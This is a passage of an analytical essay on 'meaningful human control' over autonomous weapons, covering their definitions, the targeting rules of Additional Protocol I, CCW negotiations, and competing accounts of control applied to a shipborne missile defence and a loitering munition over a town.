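# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and whether the concerns are about the weapon or its use

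## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting, and the question of system or use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and are now developing them for more kinds of targets and places. Many states, lawyers and campaigners hold that force must stay under "meaningful human control", but they disagree about how much control that requires and whether the problem is the weapons themselves or how armed forces use them. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that in November 2026 these states agreed to keep talking until 2028, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

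### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, both use almost exactly the definition above. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile". That person may know the profile well but does not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

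This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a crude device can meet it. A drone that only navigates by itself falls outside the definition, as does decision-support software, because it applies no force and only recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is probably the best-known example. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study of how the law on verifying targets applies to these weapons, reports that the gun entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without operator input during the sequence. The Israeli Harpy works over a wider area. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that patrols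 until it finds a target to crash into. Once launched, it looks for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks any radar that matches.

The other two examples are harder to classify. An anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM homes on the emissions of a radar. If an aircrew fires it at an air-defence radar they have already identified, the missile steers itself to the target but does not select it, and Sari reports that many in the CCW talks would leave such a weapon outside the definition. If the crew instead sets the same missile to attack any radar of a certain class within a search area, it begins to resemble the Harpy. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, counts anti-radiation missiles as autonomous weapons without distinguishing between these two uses.

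People disagree about anti-tank mines for a different reason. The ICRC considers mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because a vehicle's pressure serves as the sensor reading and nobody chooses the vehicle. Sari replies that a mine only reacts to a stimulus and does not choose among possible targets, and that the CCW already has a separate protocol on mines. The first point does not fully fit an anti-tank mine, because its fuse usually responds to a heavy vehicle but not to a footstep. This is primitive sorting, though it cannot distinguish a tank from a loaded farm lorry.

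The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has tried to settle such cases. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, excludes a system when the personnel behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that a system is judged under this wording by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also explained that a "specific group" means something like a particular enemy formation that the personnel have identified, and that a system that picks its own targets from within a class is still covered.

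These two tests can conflict because capability is a property of the weapon, while whether somebody has determined the specific target depends on the mission. For a missile like HARM, the dispute over system or use therefore begins with how an autonomous weapon is defined.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe a person's place in an attack by reference to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the usual three positions. An operator in the loop decides in real time to apply force to each target, as when a drone pilot releases a missile at a vehicle on the screen. An operator on the loop can override a weapon that otherwise proceeds by itself, such as a supervised Phalanx. An operator off the loop (Leveringhaus writes "out of the loop") takes no part after deployment, as with a buried mine.

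A weapon that needs a person's approval for every attack is not autonomous under the definition above. However, some systems can run with or without such approval, so the label may apply to a mode of operation rather than a machine. The vocabulary also covers only a person's role in the last minutes or seconds of an attack. It leaves out what people decided beforehand, which is a great deal in a planned operation.

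### One attack from planning to impact

Suppose a NATO force wants to suppress an enemy's air defences and plans to send a weapon of the Harpy type. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, choosing a target is a long process of narrowing the options. Political authorities approve sets of targets, analysts develop candidates, and legal advisers help check them. The table shows a simplified version of that process, continued through the weapon's flight.

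| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Political authorities and commander | They decide which kinds of target the force may attack at all, here air-defence radars |
| Development and validation | Analysts, commanders, legal advisers | They test the intelligence and judge whether radars of this type are lawful targets |
| Mission set-up | Planners and operators | They load the radar signatures and fix the search area |
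| Launch | Commander and operator | They activate the weapon, knowing the class of target but not the individual radar |
| Search | Weapon | It scans the area for emissions |
| Match | Weapon | It compares an emission with its library and treats a match as approval to attack |
| Choice | Weapon | If several radars match, it ranks them by its programmed criteria |
| Impact | Weapon | It dives on the radar |

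If the force had picked out an individual radar instead, its operators would have needed "positive identification" before firing, meaning confirmation that the object was the validated target. With the Harpy, the signature match replaces that confirmation, though a radar beside a clinic may give off the same signal as one alone on a hill. People judged the category, the area and the moment of launch, but nobody judged the individual object. Sari therefore argues that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that the division of labour is the useful thing to describe.

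### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the legal argument depends on a few articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states have not joined it, and Turkey reminded the expert group in September 2026 that it is one of them. The ICRC, however, regards the main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

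Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 41 also protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature, while others become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A hotel that houses troops is a military objective for as long as that use lasts and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Stored target profiles are therefore much better suited to identifying military objectives like the tank than ones like the hotel.

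Article 51(4) prohibits three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at one, and those using a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The first kind concerns the attacker's conduct, while the other two refer to properties of the weapon, although the article still prohibits the attack, not the weapon itself. Both sides of the dispute over system and use can therefore find support in the same paragraph. Wood reads distinction as a rule about attacks, and so about uses of weapons. The ICRC also points to a separate rule of customary law prohibiting weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, whether or not they are used.

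Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack is also indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm against the anticipated advantage, and does not forbid foreseen civilian deaths as such. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the strike lands, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know at launch.

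Under Article 57, which deals with precautions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is difficult with a weapon that nobody can recall. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander who checks properly and still makes a mistake has not necessarily broken the rule.

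Lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify must be met. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is possible only within tight limits on targets, place and duration. Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was classified. Because the last task has to wait until the weapon has found something, Sari concludes that nobody can fulfil the whole duty at activation. If that is right and no operator is watching, only the weapon's own matching process can complete the check.

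Article 36 applies long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer might therefore clear a weapon for the open sea but not for towns, provided that the state then holds its forces to the restriction. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the ICRC's arms unit, called the duty "under-implemented" in a 2016 speech reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*.

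### Where "meaningful human control" came from

None of these articles mentions human control. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a commentary on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the three elements of the original proposal. First, the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing an object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

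The organisation meant control over each individual attack. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people often dropped that qualification as use of the phrase spread. The paper appeared soon after many states had welcomed the idea at their first CCW meeting on the subject. Some speakers meant control over the weapon system, while others meant control over the functions of finding and attacking targets.

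UNIDIR thought the phrase "meaningful human control" was attractive because people without technical knowledge could use it, it did not depend on forecasts about robotics, and it left room for ethics as well as law. Its vagueness probably helped too, since it could be endorsed both by those who thought control meant that a person takes every decision to attack and by those who thought good design and reliable performance could be enough. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not contain the word "meaningful".

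### Four objections that are often run together

People who object to autonomous weapons may be making any of four claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The most sweeping claim is that every use of the weapon is wrong, even one that kills only enemy soldiers and spares every civilian. Blinding lasers are a familiar parallel. A soldier could aim one precisely at an enemy combatant, so they raise no special problem of distinction, yet in 1995 states adopted a CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind permanently. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, seemed to have this sort of wrong in mind in 2019 when he called machines that take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", words that Leveringhaus quotes and disputes. Better sensors would not resolve this objection. But an objection to machines killing people applies weakly, if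 at all, to a Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, so the objection is mainly to the combination of a weapon and a kind of target.

A second, legal claim is that no use of the weapon can comply with the law. A biological weapon that spreads a contagious disease is an example, because the attacker cannot limit its effects to the first victims, however carefully the attacker chooses them. The ICRC makes a similar argument about some autonomous weapons that rely on machine learning and may change how they function after activation in ways the user cannot foresee. Launching such a weapon would be "tantamount to blind firing".

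Whether a weapon is inherently unlawful depends largely on how many of its uses would have to break the law. The GGE on LAWS would prohibit systems that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise "incapable of being used in compliance" with the law. Almost any weapon could pass that test, because one can imagine it being used harmlessly in an empty desert. The ICRC's test is stricter, since it requires that the weapon be able to comply in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A weapon that is safe at sea but dangerous in cities might pass the first test and fail the second if its owners are expected to use it in cities. Under either test, the claim that a weapon is inherently unlawful has to be argued for particular designs. It is hard to defend for all autonomous weapons, because a ship's missile defence usually operates with no civilians nearby.

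Both of these are concerns about the system, because if they are sound, they hold however an armed force uses the weapon. The third claim is that harmless use is possible, but the weapon's properties make harmful use probable or hard to prevent. This is a concern about likely use, and anti-personnel mines illustrate it. An army can lay mines along an empty frontier, fence them, map them and clear them afterwards. In practice, mines have killed and maimed civilians on a large scale, because anyone who comes near can set them off. States first tried restrictions and precautions, and in 1997 many of them agreed to a complete ban. For autonomous weapons, the claim is a prediction about how armed forces will behave, so a single lawful use or a single atrocity cannot settle it. History gives the prediction some initial support, since armed forces, as UNIDIR pointed out, have repeatedly taken weapons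 designed for one purpose and used them for others.

The fourth claim is that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in certain places, at certain times, against certain targets or with too little care. This concern is about use, and states have treated incendiary weapons the same way. A CCW protocol forbids forces to drop them from aircraft on a military target within a concentration of civilians, but it does not ban the weapons outright. In the ICRC's example, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles can be expected to set it off. The attack is indiscriminate, although the weapon is not. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that might strike heavy construction vehicles, and adds that even this use is not automatically unlawful, since its lawfulness depends on the risk to civilians, the alternatives and the military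 advantage. Deliberate abuse is also a concern about use. Leveringhaus imagines a man who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, and argues that the wrong lies in what the man does, since he could have done the same with a bomb.

A single incident can prompt all four claims. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a soldier who has put down his rifle and is raising his hands. One critic says the machine should not have been killing soldiers at all, surrendering or not. Another says no target profile can capture surrender, so nobody can lawfully use such a weapon against people. A third expects armies under pressure to send out weapons that recognise surrender badly. A fourth blames the officer who sent this weapon to a trench where men were likely to surrender. The ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would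 not carry a significant risk of violations. This position falls between the second claim and the third, because the ICRC does not call lawful use impossible and bases its view on a judgement about what combat is usually like.

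## Human control over each attack

A person who had to judge every attack as it happened would have a chance to notice a surrendering soldier's raised hands. Several accounts of meaningful human control start from this idea, but they disagree about what the person must know, how late the person must still be able to act, and how much shooting can count as a single attack.

### Two premises and four elements

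The fullest early statement is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates at that year's CCW meeting. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36, the organisation that had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The briefing's first premise is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Its second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense.

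The first premise rules out weapons that nobody controls, and the second rules out giving a person only a nominal role. Roff and Moyes accept that neither premise establishes how much the person must understand, or how far in time and distance that person may be from the strike. They treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to agree on what human control requires, and they expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political as well as technical.

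They then list four elements that strengthen human control over a technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, it fails without catastrophe, and its users can find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
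- Identifiable people are accountable for the result, including those in the wider organisations that produce the system.

Compared with Article 36's original 2013 proposal, this list adds the properties of the technology and the possibility of intervening. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy the requirement.

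*Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a companion paper Moyes wrote for Article 36, explains why predictability depends on where the machine operates as well as on the machine itself. A commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area on land. In settings of equal complexity, a larger search area or a longer operation always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change.

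Roff and Moyes derive the requirement for human control over each attack from the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters wanted people to exercise judgement over each attack. Moyes adds that a machine that fires at a heat pattern typical of armoured vehicles is running a process whose results a commander has tried to foresee, not applying the rule of distinction.

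On this view, the judgement has to be made at the tactical level, the lowest level at which anyone must apply the law. Approving a whole campaign does not give a commander control over the attacks within it. An autonomous weapon also must not start another attack unless a person has judged that attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

The inference from Article 57 is reasonable but not conclusive. In 1977 the drafters could assume that people would make these decisions, but that assumption does not amount to a requirement for a new decision before every strike. Moyes concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly put very narrow limits on what an autonomous weapon may do, which is partly why he wants states to adopt human control as a separate requirement.

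### Human Rights Watch and the case for prohibition

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for the same CCW meeting, argues that people must control the selection and engagement of targets, and should do so over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Roff and Moyes offer their elements as a starting point for assessing technologies, but Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control and asking states to ban their development, production and use.

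The memorandum cites precedents from the law on mines. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there, so the same Claymore mine is lawful with a remote trigger but unlawful with a tripwire. States have thus sometimes made human control the dividing line between lawful and unlawful weapons, but its absence has not always been enough for a ban. The 1997 treaty leaves out mines designed for vehicles, which also go off without a human decision.

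Human Rights Watch also expects a control requirement to close the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody could be punished for a crime committed with an autonomous weapon. A commander who chooses when a weapon fires can be held liable for that choice. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, disagrees. An operator might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then does something that would be a war crime if a person did it wilfully. The operator was in control but did not act wilfully, so nobody can be held liable under international criminal law. Crootof seems right, because knowing who was in control of a weapon is not enough to make that person guilty. A control requirement would therefore also need new rules on liability.

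### From control to judgement

These accounts are more demanding if one reads "information" and "intervention" literally. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who favour limits on military robots, read them very literally. It set three minimum conditions, which Crootof quotes. The commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change, must take an active mental part in the attack with time to deliberate about the target, and must have a means of stopping the attack quickly.

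Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre replied in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that war has never worked like this. As Crootof reports, they pointed out that soldiers have lacked perfect real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They proposed instead that meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively.

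Horowitz and Scharre's first component concerns the use of weapons, not the choice of each target, and none of the three components requires anyone to watch the weapon or be able to stop it. A well-informed decision to launch might be enough. Crootof notes that the new wording would mostly shift states' disagreement to what counts as "informed" or "sufficient".

Crootof proposes that the existing law of distinction, proportionality and precautions set the minimum for any definition of control. Human control can add to these duties, but Crootof would reject any definition that put it ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the attack, but the munition may endanger fewer people on both sides. The principle is attractive, but applying it to a particular autonomous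 weapon requires comparing the risks, and Crootof says only that such weapons "may" reduce them.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

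The US Department of Defense also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must go through rigorous checks of its hardware and software and perform reliably under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand it, see its status, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. Those who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2012 edition also allowed forces to use supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. Senior officials could approve other uses.

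The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement. It sets no maximum area or duration and does not require a person to approve each attack. Its central clause governs how weapons are designed, so a weapon can comply by giving commanders the opportunity to use their judgement, and a decision made at launch might count as using it. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities.

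Human Rights Watch thinks that "judgment" and "control" are meant to express the same idea, but that "control" is more likely to ensure that people can reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack. Israel, by contrast, preferred "judgment", according to the memorandum, and argued that people already exercise it when they design, test and deploy weapons, so no new requirement was needed.

The directive came under revision again on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement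 over the use of force. The update might relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy, according to an analysis in Small Wars Journal. In July, Tan (2026) found in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Congress might write part of the old text into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules into statute. The bill does not explain what that judgement would involve either.

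### Different levels of control for different attacks

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), blame much of this disagreement on the search for one formula. They argue that a single rule for every weapon and every use will be too permissive or too strict. Their example of a permissive rule is the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an operation, which leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards, even among civilians. A rule is too strict if it demands the same control over a rocket defence system as over a weapon that searches for targets in a town. They wrote the report for ICRAC, whose own 2014 conditions come close to being too strict in this way.

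They start instead from the purposes of human control, which are to prevent breaches of the law when the machine errs, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it behaves. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from those of the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

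| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the targets and starts every attack |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects the target | Approves it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| L5 | Selects and attacks, following goals set at planning or activation | Takes no further part |

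Only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous on the usual definition. By default, a person must choose the targets, as at L1 or L2. States may agree internationally on exceptions in the form of "if–then" rules. Approval at L3 could be enough for targets that planners have already identified, or in a well-structured setting where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Supervision at L4 could be enough for defending occupied sites and vehicles, but L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable and so count in favour of L1 or L2.

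In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) also argue that the control required depends on circumstances, but they don't rank control on a single scale. They say control must reduce or compensate for uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, when and where. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack.

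Three kinds of measure serve this purpose. The first is to limit the weapon itself. Designers and users can restrict its target types, where and when it operates, and the force it applies, and they can make it shut down if it malfunctions or strays. Limiting target types works fairly well for incoming missiles or warships, but not for a bridge, whose legal status may change while the weapon is active.

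Other measures limit the environment in which the weapon is used. A force can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships or aircraft, or put up barriers and warning signs on land. These steps are much harder where people live. The remaining measures provide for supervision by a person who follows the attack and can veto a strike or deactivate the weapon. The supervisor needs a good view of the target, a communication link and enough time, and people often supervise machines badly even with all three.

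Boulanin and colleagues expect forces to combine these measures in a mix that depends on the case. They think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. They consider it necessary in all circumstances for weapons used against people, and leave open whether even that is enough, because a person can surrender or be wounded from one moment to the next. Supervision may be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances for weapons used against objects.

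Some of the lawyers and engineers they consulted believed that better technology would one day remove the need for such limits, while others believed that the law requires human judgement whatever machines can do. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum for now. This account's advantage over the others is that people can agree on the measures without first agreeing on why they are needed.

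### A ship and a town

Two cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a warship in open water uses a gun like the Phalanx, which finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. The crew has warned civilian aircraft to stay away. In the second, a force launches a loitering munition to search a town for two hours and dive on the first vehicle that matches its profile of a military truck. Its users chose the profile and the area, but after launch nobody can watch or recall it.

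The second case has a rough parallel in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People chose where the drones would attack, and AI identified the targets. This is much easier to do in a field at the front than in a town.

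The table shows how each account applies to the two cases. Most accounts do not discuss both cases, so several verdicts are inferences from the accounts' general conditions.

| Account | Ship's missile defence | Munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's conditions of 2014 | Fails, because nobody has time to deliberate about each missile | Fails all three conditions |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably passes, if one raid counts as one attack | Probably fails, because the user knows too little about what the munition will meet |
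| Human Rights Watch | Unclear; passes if the power to stop the gun counts as control | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes only if the commander knows enough to be sure that the attack is lawful |
| US directive | Passes, if properly tested and operated | Left to the officials who decide what is "appropriate" |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes at L4, once states have agreed on the exception | Fails, because it operates at L5 |
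| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes, given the target, the place and the supervision | Fails without supervision |

No account permits the munition without further conditions. Under the looser accounts, the problem is that the commander does not know whether it will mistake a delivery lorry for a military truck, or hit a real military truck parked outside a school. A commander who had somehow ruled out such cases for the next two hours might meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard. Under the stricter accounts, the strike would still be objectionable because nobody could have stopped it.

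Suppose the force adds a live video link and an operator who can veto the strike. Boulanin and colleagues might now accept the munition if its users also kept the area small and the time short. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, because they reserve supervised autonomy for defence and want a person to choose the target for weapons like this one, which loiters over a town. The two groups disagree about how far vetoing strikes can replace choosing targets, and the answer depends on how well operators use their vetoes in practice.

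### Is control over individual attacks a disguised ban?

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons rather than conditions on their use. If a person must take part in every attack for it to be permissible, no off-the-loop weapon can qualify, however harmless its target or careful its users. Wood thinks a principle of control should guide the development and use of these weapons, which this requirement cannot do.

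Wood also argues that the requirement would forbid weapons that few people object to. Anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, often work with nobody in or on the loop. Defensive cyber tools have to act faster than people can. The requirement might also forbid weapons without any autonomy, such as a munition that splits into several warheads with separate targets, because the people who fire it cannot foresee the exact conditions when it splits.

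Human Rights Watch does seek a ban, as Wood charges, but it hardly disguises this, since its memorandum calls for one on the first page. Wood acknowledges that such groups also campaign openly, but objects that they present a principle as neutral when it has the same result as a ban. Yet a principle is not flawed just because a whole class of weapons fails it. The rule that attackers must be able to limit a weapon's effects excludes contagious biological weapons, and that is no reason to doubt the rule. Wood therefore has to show that the requirement is unjustified. Wood tries to show this with the accepted defences and a separate argument that limits fixed before launch can supply the necessary control.

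The missile defence example works only if an "individual attack" means a single strike. Wood attributes this reading to the critics and adds that it conflicts with international law, in which an attack can be a larger concerted effort. But Roff and Moyes write that an attack "can involve multiple applications of force to multiple target objects", and Moyes repeats the point in the companion paper. On their reading, an officer who activates the ship's gun as a salvo approaches can control one attack, however many missiles the gun then destroys.

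Human Rights Watch does not define an attack so explicitly, but its memorandum describes fully autonomous weapons as something that "could be developed" within years. The Phalanx had by then been in service for more than thirty years, so the organisation evidently did not have it in mind. This defence is weaker than Roff and Moyes's because it depends on what the organisation meant to prohibit, not on a definition that separates the two kinds of weapon.

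### What counts as one attack

Requiring human control over each attack guarantees less if one attack can contain many strikes. Additional Protocol I does not limit how many it can contain. Article 49 counts any violent act against the enemy as an attack, "whether in offence or in defence", so the ship's gunfire is not exempt merely because it is defensive, but the definition does not specify a size or duration. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has defined the individual attack "in practical terms". They think it is partly an open question how close together the targets must be and how long the attack may last.

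Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues report one view that it begins when the autonomous weapon detects or selects a target. They prefer the moment of activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet found it. They cite a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally felt that laying a mine becomes an attack once the mine directly endangers a person.

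The disguised-ban objection depends heavily on when the attack is taken to begin. If the attack on the town begins when the munition selects a truck, nobody takes part in it, and a requirement of human control over each attack prohibits every off-the-loop weapon. If it begins at launch, a person started it, and the requirement no longer rules out these weapons by definition. The user must instead be able to foresee, at launch, what the munition might do in the next two hours. That may be just as hard to satisfy in a town, but the difficulty comes from the place and the duration, and a shorter flight over an empty plain could meet the requirement.

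Activation is a less natural starting point for an attack in the ship's case. An officer may switch on the gun days before any missile appears, when there is nothing for it to endanger, and it would be odd to say that the ship had been attacking throughout that time. It would be more sensible to count the response to one raid as an attack, but neither view of when an attack begins directly leads to that.

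Moyes worries that the concept of a single attack could be stretched too far. If armed forces send autonomous weapons across a region for days and call the whole operation one attack, a commander could approve it based on its expected total effects, even though some of the strikes would be unlawful if judged separately. Legal reviews of new weapons would offer little protection, because the reviewers would be applying a concept that the weapons had helped to widen. Moyes sees requiring human control over attacks as a way to limit how much can count as one attack.

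That is a good reason to want a limit, but it does not establish what the limit should be. If human control is required over each single strike, Wood's objection succeeds and the ship's defence is hard to justify. If it is required only over a whole campaign, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Anything in between needs criteria for how large an area, how long a period and what mix of targets one human judgement can cover.

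### How far the graded accounts escape the objection

The graded accounts try to provide such criteria, and both allow the ship's defensive system. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS as systems for which supervision might be enough. They expect these exceptions to reduce states' resistance to a general requirement. Wood's objection therefore doesn't apply to the graded accounts in the case of supervised defences.

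It still applies to weapons that nobody supervises. Amoroso and Tamburrini explicitly exclude L5, but some of the defences on Wood's list operate at that level. A system that protects a tank from rockets may have only a fraction of a second to act, so its crew can't veto an attack and can only decide whether to switch the system on. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to prohibit such a system, count the on–off switch as supervision, or add an exception to their ban on L5. Their exceptions also depend on international agreement, and any one state can block consensus in the CCW. Until states agree, the strict default would apply even to the Phalanx.

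Boulanin and colleagues avoid this problem more completely. They allow that some weapons used against objects may need no supervision if other limits make the effects sufficiently certain, so their account does not even imply a ban on off-the-loop weapons. But it settles fewer cases in advance. Someone has to decide whether the area is small enough and the civilians far enough away, and an army in a hurry may be too lenient. The main argument for keeping a strict default is that it reduces this risk.

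There is also reason to doubt how much supervision contributes on the ship. Crootof points out that defensive weapons are effective because they can engage a threat possibly before anyone knows it exists. An officer with a second or two to object can hardly assess each missile. The defence is acceptable mainly because its targets are missiles and the sea around it is empty of civilians, both of which people arranged before the first shot.

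## Human control through planning, design and command

Several writers think the debate about control has focused too much on the moment of attack and too little on what people do beforehand. Some of them locate control in the military organisation that plans and orders an attack, and others in how a machine's behaviour relates to people's reasons for using it.

### A strike on a target the pilot never sees

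Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how air forces already attack targets. Her example is an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to programmed coordinates.

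Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of expected civilian harm, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined the target. The pilot then follows a cycle that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

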